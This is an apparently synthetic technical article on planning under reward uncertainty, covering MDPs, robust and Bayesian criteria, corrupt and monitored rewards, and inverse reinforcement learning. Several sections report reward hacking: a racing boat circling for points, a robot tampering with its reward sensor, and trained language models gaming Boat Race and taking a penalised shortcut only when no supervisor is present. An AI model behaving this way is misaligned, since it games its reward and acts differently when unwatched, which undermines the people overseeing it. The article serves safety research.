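# Planning when the intended reward is uncertain: sets of candidate reward functions, robust planning and Bayesian priors

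## The problem: one known world, several possible rewards

In planning under reward uncertainty, an agent (a program or machine that makes a series of decisions) has a reliable model of where each action leads but does not know exactly what it is supposed to achieve. It has several candidate reward functions, rules that assign a number to each action in each situation, and any of them might express what its designer or user wants. Bayesian planning assigns a probability to each reward function and maximises the average reward, weighted by those probabilities. Robust planning uses no probabilities and looks for behaviour that performs acceptably whichever reward function is correct. The subject grew out of operations research and statistical decision theory, and it matters to AI safety because designers often fail to write down the reward they mean.

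### States, policies and return

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function $r$, an initial distribution $p_0$ over states, and the probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

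A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state.

Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, which the planner has to boil down to one number. The usual way is to discount: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum:

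$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s_t, a_t)]$$

(If the reward also depends on the next state, one can replace it by its average over next states, which changes nothing in the return.)

This is an average over infinitely many possible trajectories, and in that form it is awkward to compare across reward functions. It becomes much easier after a change of bookkeeping. Instead of following trajectories, count how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

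$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

This is the occupancy measure. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the chance of being at that pair times the reward there. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add up over all steps, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The result is

$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

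A policy's return is the inner product of its occupancy measure $\mu^{\pi}$ and the reward function. The entries of $\mu^{\pi}$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead normalize the occupancy measure to a probability distribution and define return as the expected reward of a state-action pair drawn from it, which multiplies every return by $1-\gamma$.

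Nearly everything else depends on this formula, because it makes return linear in the reward. If one reward function is halfway between two others, a policy's return under it is halfway between the policy's returns under those two. If two reward functions differ only at a state that a policy never visits, the policy has the same return under both. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the size of the returns, which matters when comparing returns across reward functions.

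The occupancy measure depends on the policy, the transitions and the starting distribution, but not on the reward. Discounted time in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the inflow from state-action pairs. Grand-Clément shows that these balance equations define a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces) that contains the occupancy measure of every policy, and that its corners correspond to stationary deterministic policies. The reward function gives a direction, and planning for a single reward function means finding the point of the polytope farthest in that direction.

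### Reward misspecification and the boat that circled

Most people understand the aim of the video game CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that researchers trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

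The score was a proxy reward, a stand-in for the one the researchers intended. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the boat as an example of a corrupt reward process and puts the intended reward for circling at 0, since the boat makes no progress along the track and loses. This kind of mismatch is called reward misspecification. The proxy ranks policies differently from the intended reward, so an agent can get better at the proxy while getting worse at the task.

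A small error in the specified reward can lead to the worst possible policy. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states. In an ordinary state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then to a goal with a large reward $M$, after which the wait starts again. Suppose the designer regards the intermediate state as progress and gives it a reward of $M/20$, but sets every other reward correctly. If the wait is long enough and $M$ is large enough, the best policy under this proxy stays in the intermediate state forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest the environment allows.

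Errors like this are easy to make. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people find it extremely difficult to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, and that an MDP requires such a number for every state and action. People also confuse a state that is good in itself with a state from which good things are reachable, which is the mistake in Van Roy's example.

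### How this differs from not knowing the transitions

The boat had learned to exploit the timing of the targets, and a more accurate model of the lagoon would presumably have made it circle better. Nothing suggests that a mistake about how the game worked caused its failure.

An agent that is unsure about transitions can estimate them by taking actions and counting the outcomes. It generally cannot learn the intended reward this way. Regan and Boutilier note that nobody can observe a reward function directly, except in very specific settings with simple and objective measures of performance, and they call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction". They add that dynamics are often stable within a domain while rewards vary with the user. For example, a drug's effects on a hospital's patients don't depend much on who runs the ward, but two patients may disagree about how much discomfort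 an extra month of life is worth.

The mathematics differs too, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The chance of reaching a distant state is a product of the chances along the way. For example, suppose a corridor has two doors, each of which opens with probability $p$, and a prize of 1 at the end. Without discounting, the return is $p^2$. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average return is 1/2, but plugging in the average value $p = 1/2$ gives 1/4. If the doors are always open and the prize is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the average return is 1/2, which is also the return for the average prize.

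Tractable methods for uncertain transitions usually assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case at one state can vary independently of the worst case at another. Grand-Clément shows that when the rewards are uncertain instead, some stationary policy is optimal without this assumption, and a planner can compute one if the set of rewards is reasonably simple. Research nevertheless started with uncertain transitions, the harder problem. According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), most earlier work on imprecise MDPs dealt with transitions, alone or together with rewards, and the studies of rewards alone that it lists date from 2009 and 2010.

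### Fixing the dynamics and letting the reward vary

In the general case, a hypothesis about the agent's situation consists of some dynamics and a reward function. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a finite set of such pairs, each with one transition function and one cost function. This generality can make problems computationally hard. Grand-Clément proves that when rewards may depend on the next state, even checking how badly a given policy could do is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large instance.

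If we now hold the dynamics $P$ fixed, the hypotheses are $(P, r_1), (P, r_2), \dots, (P, r_K)$. Each $r_i$ is a candidate reward, which the agent treats as possibly the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the common part a "Markov decision process without reward", an MDP whose reward function is left unspecified.

Because the candidates share the same dynamics, the agent can compute any policy's return under every candidate. For a stationary policy, it solves one system of linear equations to get the occupancy measure, then uses that measure to take a weighted sum of each candidate's rewards. It doesn't have to simulate the world again for each candidate.

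Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose one candidate reward function gives 1 for each room, and another gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic returns 1 under both candidates. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen returns 2 under the first and 0 under the second. The robot can compute all of these returns before it acts, but it cannot work out from the dynamics which candidate its owner has in mind.

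Sharing the dynamics also means that the agent's movements give no evidence about which hypothesis is true, as they would if the hypotheses differed in their transitions. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with a discount factor of 1/2, action 1 in model A finishes with a return of 1, while action 2 leaves the agent where it is. Model B swaps these effects, and finishing there gives a return of 4. A stationary policy that secures the full 1 under model A must always take action 1, so it gets 0 under model B. A policy that takes action 1 and then switches to action 2 also gets 1 under model A, but it gets 2 under model B, because an agent that has not moved after action 1 must be in model B.

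When the candidate rewards share the same dynamics, they all predict the same transitions with the same probabilities. An agent therefore cannot learn which reward is intended from transitions alone, however long it explores. Evidence about the reward has to come from another source, such as an informative reward signal or a person's answers. Shared dynamics also mean that stationary policies can achieve every combination of returns across the candidates that policies based on past states and actions can achieve.

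If the model of the dynamics is wrong, the computed returns can be wrong under every candidate reward, and adding more candidates does not protect against this. Assuming known dynamics is therefore reasonable for a robot in a well-mapped building, but not for an agent that is still learning what its actions do.

### Probabilities or a bare set

The agent can represent its uncertainty with a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability of being the intended reward. It can instead keep only the list of candidates, without probabilities. This is known as Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. Regan and Boutilier call the list a "feasible reward set", which contains all the reward functions consistent with a user's stated bounds, the user's answers, or observed behaviour.

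Using a prior requires assigning probabilities to the candidate rewards, and there may be no basis for those numbers. A set without probabilities requires less but loses information, since it treats a far-fetched candidate the same as a likely one. However, a set supports guarantees that hold for every reward in it, while a prior supports statements about the average. Such a guarantee is useful only if the set contains the intended reward.

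There are also options between a bare list of candidate rewards and a single prior. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) represents uncertainty by a closed convex set of probability distributions and values an action by its lowest expected reward over that set. The paper assumes the reward function is known and the agent is uncertain about what it will observe, but the same method can be applied to candidate rewards. A set containing one distribution is then an ordinary prior, while a set containing every distribution over the candidates amounts to the bare list, because the most pessimistic distribution puts all its weight on the worst candidate.

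Choosing by the worst case goes back to Abraham Wald, who began developing statistical decision theory in the early 1940s, according to the econometrician Manski. Another criterion is regret, the shortfall from the best result achievable under the reward that turns out to be right. It goes back to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it, according to Regan and Boutilier.

### The steps of the task

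An early mistake carries through to the end. If the set of candidate rewards leaves out the intended one, for example, choosing the decision rule carefully does not make up for it.

1. Separate the rewards: the numbers the agent receives, the reward functions it considers possible, and the hidden reward by which people will judge it.
2. Build the set of candidates from whatever evidence there is, wide enough to include the hidden reward and narrow enough to leave something worth doing.
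3. Choose a rule that turns a policy's many returns, one for each candidate, into a single score.
4. Compute a policy that does well by that rule.
5. Revise the set, or the probabilities over it, as evidence about the reward comes in.
6. Judge the policy by the return it earns under the hidden reward, and compare it with what planning from a prior would have earned.

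## Separate the observed, candidate and hidden rewards

Planning under reward uncertainty involves three kinds of reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives at each step. The candidate rewards are the functions the agent plans with. The hidden reward is the intended function, which the agent never sees but people use to judge it.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making the sensor show the maximum reward. The observed, candidate and hidden rewards differ in this example as follows.

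| Reward | Who has access to it | Its value in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The agent, as a number at each step | 1, the maximum |
| Candidate | The agent, as a list of hypotheses | 1 if showering is the task, 0 if the sensor is faulty |
| Hidden | The people who judge the agent | 0, if they want a clean house |

A proxy reward can produce the observed reward. In the boat race, for example, the scoring rule produced the points that the agent received.

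### What goes wrong when two of them are merged

An agent that treats the observed reward as the hidden one will stay in the shower. Everitt and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem on a small grid. Four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. They trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. After a million steps, the agent seemed to have almost solved the task, with an average observed reward of 0.924, but its average true reward was 0.009.

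Confusing the observed reward with a candidate is a subtler mistake. A candidate gives a value to every state and action, including those for which the agent receives no reading. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a small world with a button that turns reward monitoring on and off. The agent pays a penalty while monitoring is on, and sees no rewards from the environment while it is off. The best policy is to go to the rightmost cell with monitoring off, because the reward there counts whether or not the agent sees it. An agent that treated a missing reading as a reward of zero would have no reason to go there unmonitored. (It does have to press the button at some point, or it would never find out that the rightmost cell is the good one.)

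The remaining confusion is between a candidate reward and the hidden reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) describes an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which is either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. A cautious agent plans as if there were a snake on the left, and takes the gold. This is a reasonable way to plan, but the chest may still be there. If it is, the agent has lost the difference in value between the chest and the gold, even though it has lost nothing according to its own pessimistic candidate.

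### Transitions carry no evidence about the reward

A short calculation shows why an agent cannot learn the intended reward from transitions alone. Write $h$ for a history of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n$, and $h_t$ for the part of it up to state $s_t$. If $r_i$ is the hidden reward, the probability of this history under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Pr(h \mid r_i) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

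The reward $r_i$ appears nowhere on the right-hand side. The starting distribution and the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, and the policy can only respond to what the agent has seen. So for any two candidates,

$$\frac{\Pr(h \mid r_i)}{\Pr(h \mid r_j)} = 1$$

This quantity is the likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior odds between two hypotheses to get the new odds. Here the ratio is 1, so the odds never change. An agent that has a list of candidates without probabilities cannot rule any of them out, because every history that is possible under one candidate is possible under all of them.

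The argument depends on the agent choosing the actions. If a person who knows the hidden reward chose them instead, the choices would depend on which candidate is correct, so $\pi$ would no longer cancel and the actions would be evidence about the reward. Inverse reward design similarly treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wanted.

Suppose now that the agent also receives a signal $o_t$ at each step, such as an observed reward or a rating, and that candidate $r_i$ gives this signal the probability $Q_i(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. Everything else cancels as before, and what remains is

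$$\frac{\Pr(h, o \mid r_i)}{\Pr(h, o \mid r_j)} = \prod_t \frac{Q_i(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{Q_j(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

If the two candidates predict the same signals everywhere the agent can go, this ratio is also 1, and no amount of experience will distinguish them. Otherwise, the agent can collect evidence by going where their predictions differ.

The cleaning robot's owner may want every room cleaned or only the attic. Suppose an owner who wants every room cleaned praises the robot 80 percent of the time when it cleans the bedroom, and an owner who only cares about the attic praises it 60 percent of the time, to be polite. Praise then multiplies the odds in favour of "every room" by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. If the odds start even, praise for eight of ten bedroom cleanings brings them to about 2.5 to 1, and praise for eighty of a hundred brings them to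 about 9,400 to 1. Praise for cleaning the attic would not change the odds if both kinds of owner give it equally often.

The calculation assumes that the robot knows the 80 and 60 percent figures. If both kinds of owner in fact praise 80 percent of the time, the robot becomes nearly certain which kind it has, even though the feedback can't distinguish them. So feedback helps when its distribution depends on the hidden reward and the agent knows roughly how.

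### When some rewards never arrive

The simplest failure of the signal is silence. A monitored MDP is an ordinary MDP with an extra component, the monitor, that controls which rewards the agent sees. The monitor might be a human supervisor, or a set of sensors that covers part of a building. It is truthful, in that it either shows the real reward or shows nothing. If the supervisor goes home, the readings stop but the task stays the same. (Kazemipour and colleagues call the number that the agent sees the "proxy reward". In the terms used here it is the observed reward.)

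Kazemipour and colleagues define the set of problems that the agent cannot tell apart. These problems have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor, and differ only in the average rewards that the agent can never observe. This gives a set of candidate rewards without anyone having to invent them, because each unobservable reward could take any value within its known range.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on whether it affects the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the agent cannot distinguish. It calls a problem unsolvable if no such policy exists, and hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of them, as when the agent never observes any reward. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a problem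 is unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. The first definition seems more useful for planning. If the unseen object on the left could be worth at most a silver coin, going up to the gold would be best under every candidate, and the agent could act optimally without finding out what the object was.

A learning agent cannot tell at first whether a reward is hard or impossible to observe. Many learning algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to rarely tried actions, typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has observed the reward. If the reward never appears, $N$ stays at zero, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps going back to look. Kazemipour and colleagues instead assume the lowest possible value for any reward the agent has not yet seen. This assumption alone could stop the agent from looking for unseen rewards, so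 they alternate it with a routine that tries to observe every observable reward. In their experiments, the agent reached the optimal policy when all rewards were observable, and the policy that is best in the worst case when some were not.

### When the observed reward is corrupt

A truthful monitor is a generous assumption, and the shower sensor violates it. Everitt and colleagues model a channel that can report false values. Their corrupt reward MDP has a true reward function $\dot R$, which gives each state a value between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward in a state into the reward that the agent observes there:

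$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

$C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged in a healthy state, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The true reward here is the hidden reward, and each pair of a true reward function and a corruption function is a hypothesis about what produced the observations. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is the total undiscounted true reward that the best policy for the actual world would earn over $t$ steps, minus what the agent earns. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over a class $\mathcal M$ of possible worlds.

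Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that rewards take finitely many evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function on these values. Then for any policy $\pi$, any starting state and any $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi', t)$$

In other words, the worst-case regret of the cleverest agent is at least half that of the worst agent.

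The proof pairs each world with a mirror world that has the same transitions but a true reward of $1 - \dot R(s)$. The mirror world's corruption function undoes this reversal before applying $C_s$, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1, and the agent behaves identically in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it earns $t - G$ in the mirror world.

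Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The agent's regret there is $M - G$. The best total in the mirror world is $t - m$, so the agent's regret there is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the original world to make $M - m$ as large as possible gives the theorem.

The constant 1/2 cannot be improved in general. If there are two states and the agent can move freely between them, choosing by coin toss at every step has a worst-case regret of exactly half the maximum.

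Because the theorem allows any corruption, the observed reward has no necessary connection to the hidden one, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising. In practice, an agent needs some assumption about how rewards are corrupted. They reject the obvious assumption, that observed and hidden rewards differ by at most a small amount, because all their examples violate it. The error in the shower sensor, for instance, is large. They assume instead that some states are known to be safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.

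This limit is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. They construct easy worlds in which the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. Many states have high rewards, and at most two are corrupt. For almost any prior, the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

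Once the agent has seen every observed reward, it settles on the state its prior favours given those rewards. It fails because the class contains another world with the same observed rewards, which the agent therefore cannot rule out. In that world, the chosen state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest.

How serious this is for Bayesian planning depends on the prior. The result concerns the worst world in the class, which the agent may have had good reason to consider very unlikely. The agent's regret, averaged over its own prior, is as low as any agent's could be. The theorem should concern someone who doubts the prior or needs a guarantee for every world in the class.

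Randomising can protect against the worst case without any new data. Everitt and colleagues study a quantilising agent, which picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If many states are good and few are corrupt, it will probably land on a good one. Under the same easy conditions, with a suitable threshold, its regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2$$

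where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This comes to about 0.06 if 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. On the small grid with four good tiles, quantilising agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, against 0.009 for Q-learning. With only one good tile, the averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied a lot from run to run, as one would expect of an agent that makes a single random choice and sticks to it.

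### Checking one state's reward from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward reading for a state only while it is in that state. If a robot's sensor breaks whenever it is in the shower, every reading it gets about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for the alternative, in which an agent in one state can receive a reading about the reward of another. The robot could, for example, ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

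Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 while in A and 1 while in B. The true rewards of A and B could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 if B is corrupt, or both be 1 if A is. An agent with decoupled feedback reads the rewards of both states while in each state, and here it gets 0 for A and 1 for B both times. Any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the hidden rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B.

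The general condition is that the agent can read each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states. A reading from a safe state gives the true reward. Without one, the agent takes the majority reading, which is correct because at most $q$ of the more than $2q$ readings can be false. If the agent can also travel between all states, it learns the true reward function in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's regret per step then goes to zero.

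Extra vantage points help because two hypotheses that predict the same readings from one place may predict different readings from another, so the likelihood ratio between them can move away from 1. This gets around the no-free-lunch theorem only if corruption is also limited. Everitt and colleagues point out that without that limit, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

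The limit is plausible when the fault lies in the agent's sensors, because a sensor that fails when it gets wet in the shower can still work in the kitchen. A supervisor who misunderstands the task will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues expect that careful human evaluations given in the lab and stories about human life will meet the condition for sensory faults under fairly realistic assumptions. They are less confident about learning from watching a person act, since this mostly reveals the value of states near the current one.

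### Rewards that depend on something unobserved

So far the agent has always known which state it was in. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that care about things they do not directly perceive, like a donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa and will probably never see the result. The reward depends on the unobserved state of the world, so the agent has to estimate the reward by experiment, which may be expensive.

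Sometimes no experiment can determine which hypothesis is true. In Kosoy's simplest example, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and it can't find out because it observes the same thing in both states. Kosoy presents this as uncertainty about transitions. But since the agent never sees the states, one can swap the names "good" and "bad" in one of the hypotheses. The two hypotheses then have identical transitions and opposite rewards, so this is also a case of shared dynamics.

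Replacing the unknown reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has seen, is another way of confusing the candidates with the hidden reward. Kosoy shows that this substitution leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged but distorts regret. In the example, with even odds, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy therefore has an expected return of 5, and the agent appears to have no regret. But an agent that knew the right action would earn 9.5, including 1/2 for the starting state, so the real regret is 4.5.

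Kosoy's remedy is to let the reward depend only on observable consequences, meaning how the current situation would respond to whatever the agent might do next. For every such reward function that meets some mathematical conditions, there is an experiment that ends with probability 1 and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see each ball's colour clearly, and it can learn what the colour means for its task by weighing a ball.

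Experiments can be destructive. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter lets the agent see the contents, but it also ruins them and throws the machinery into chaos, so the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and work without seeing the results. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a simpler setting, in which the agent sees the states but must learn the transitions. The bound grows with the expected length of the experiment and goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, assuming the agent cannot get trapped.

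This result helps less with shared dynamics than it might appear to. In Kosoy's theorem, the agent knows the rule that links rewards to consequences but doesn't know the consequences, so once the robot learns the weights, it knows the reward. If it already knew every weight but was unsure whether its owner wanted the balls sorted by weight or by colour, weighing them would not help.

The agent could, however, ask the owner. If the owner counts as part of the environment, the candidates no longer share all their dynamics, because the owner's answer depends on which candidate is correct. The transitions between balls and bins are still the same under every candidate, so the evidence comes from the owner's reply. The problem of reward queries is choosing what to ask when each question carries a penalty.

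### Observed and hidden reward in AI Safety Gridworlds

Researchers also use the distinction between observed and hidden reward to test agents. In 2017, Leike and colleagues introduced AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid environments. In five of them, the agent's reward differs from a performance function that the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the grids to text so that language models can play them.

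Four models first played the environments without any training on the task: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. Each played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps in every environment. Smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were then trained with GRPO directly on the observed reward in four of the environments. In GRPO, the model plays several episodes from the same start, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

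The observed and hidden rewards differ in two of the four training environments, Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalizes taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but taking it counts as a violation either way. In Boat Race, the observed reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward tracks progress around the circuit.

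| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-7B, trained (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B, trained | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
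| Boat Race | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, trained | about 22 | near 0 |

The prompts for the untrained models show the grid and the available moves but no rewards, so a model has to guess the task from the symbols. A gap between the two scores then shows that it guessed wrong or played badly. Çağatan and Zhao say that these models show specification gaming, meaning that they exploit flaws in the reward, but this seems too strong because the prompts give them no reward to exploit. A high hidden score can also be luck. In an environment that tests whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

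The trained models are better evidence, since they did optimise the observed reward. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models scored close to the minimum on both measures. After training in Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models moved back and forth over a single arrow tile for an observed reward of about 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps, got about 24. The two behaviours are almost indistinguishable by observed reward, but about 48 points apart on the hidden one. (The 14B runs in these two environments stopped before training had fully converged.)

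It helps to tell a model what its task is. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The Thinking version scored more than twice that without being told, so some of the Instruct version's shortfall must come from how well it plays.

According to Çağatan and Zhao, the trained models failed mainly because they immediately found a locally rewarding strategy and never explored others. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves did not change the outcome. A small training bonus for more random outputs also made no difference, and a larger one made the outputs incoherent.

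Lack of exploration is a plausible explanation for the failure in Boat Race, because full laps earn slightly more observed reward than going back and forth. It fits Absent Supervisor less well, because the shortcut earns more observed reward than the long way round when no supervisor is present. An agent that explored thoroughly and optimised that reward would still take the shortcut.

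## Build the set of candidate rewards

An agent that cannot learn the intended reward from transitions needs a set of possibilities to plan with. Designers can write the set by hand, put bounds on how much each feature of a situation matters, collect every reward that would explain someone's behaviour, or combine several reward functions that disagree. (Sets of rewards that correlate with a proxy, and ensembles of learned reward models, are further options for an agent that starts from a proxy.)

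### Lists and bounded weights

The cleaning robot's two candidates, "every room" and "only the attic", are a short hand-written list. Such a list takes little effort to write, and the owner can read it and object to it, but it includes only the candidates its writer thought of.

A designer who knows which features matter, but not how much, can describe a much larger set. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses rewards of the form $r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists the features of a state and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. In one example, a personal assistant has to book one of four flights for its owner, Alice. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. But she has usually booked cheaper flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

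| Flight | Cost in dollars | Hours | Score with weights (−1, −9) | Score with weights (−9, −1) | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | −82 | −18 | under 0.25 dollars |
| B | 2 | 5 | −47 | −23 | 0.25 to 1.33 dollars |
| C | 6 | 2 | −24 | −56 | 1.33 to 3 dollars |
| D | 9 | 1 | −18 | −82 | over 3 dollars |

The two sources lead to opposite choices of flight, D and A. But if Alice's real preferences lie in between, B or C could be best. The assistant can keep all these possibilities by writing the weights as $(-a, -b)$, with $a + b = 10$ and $a$ anywhere from 1 to 9.

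Each answer from Alice then adds a linear constraint. If she prefers B to A, then $2a + 5b \le a + 9b$, so $a$ is at most 8. If she prefers C to D, then $a$ is at least 2.5. Between these limits only B or C can be best, so one more question determines which it is.

The same method works for policies. Let $F^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted count of each feature under policy $\pi$. The policy's return is $\theta \cdot F^{\pi}$, so a preference for one policy over another restricts $\theta$ to one side of a hyperplane. Several such preferences, together with bounds on the weights, leave a polytope of possible weights. Since return is linear in $\theta$, a policy's worst return over the polytope occurs at a corner.

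All of this depends on having the right features. If Alice hates changing planes and the list contains only cost and time, no choice of $a$ and $b$ will represent what she wants.

### Rewards that explain a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. The simplest version assumes that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ is optimal. The feasible set then contains every reward function under which no policy achieves a higher return than $\pi^E$. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) treats all these rewards as equally plausible, so the result is a set with no probability distribution over it.

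There is an explicit formula for this set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the demonstrator acts optimally from every state, the discounted version is

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') - A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and it equals the demonstrator's return from that state onwards. $A(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once and then following the demonstrator. It must be zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others.

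The demonstration reveals little about the reward. Suppose there are 10 states with 4 actions each, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. A reward function has 40 entries, and the formula also has 40 free numbers, made up of 10 values of $V$ and 30 losses. The demonstration imposes inequalities on the entries but doesn't fix any of them. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

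If the agent will do the same task in the same environment, it doesn't need to know which reward in the set is correct. The demonstrator's policy is optimal under all of them, so the agent can copy it. The agent needs to know more about the reward if the environment changes or the demonstrator makes mistakes.

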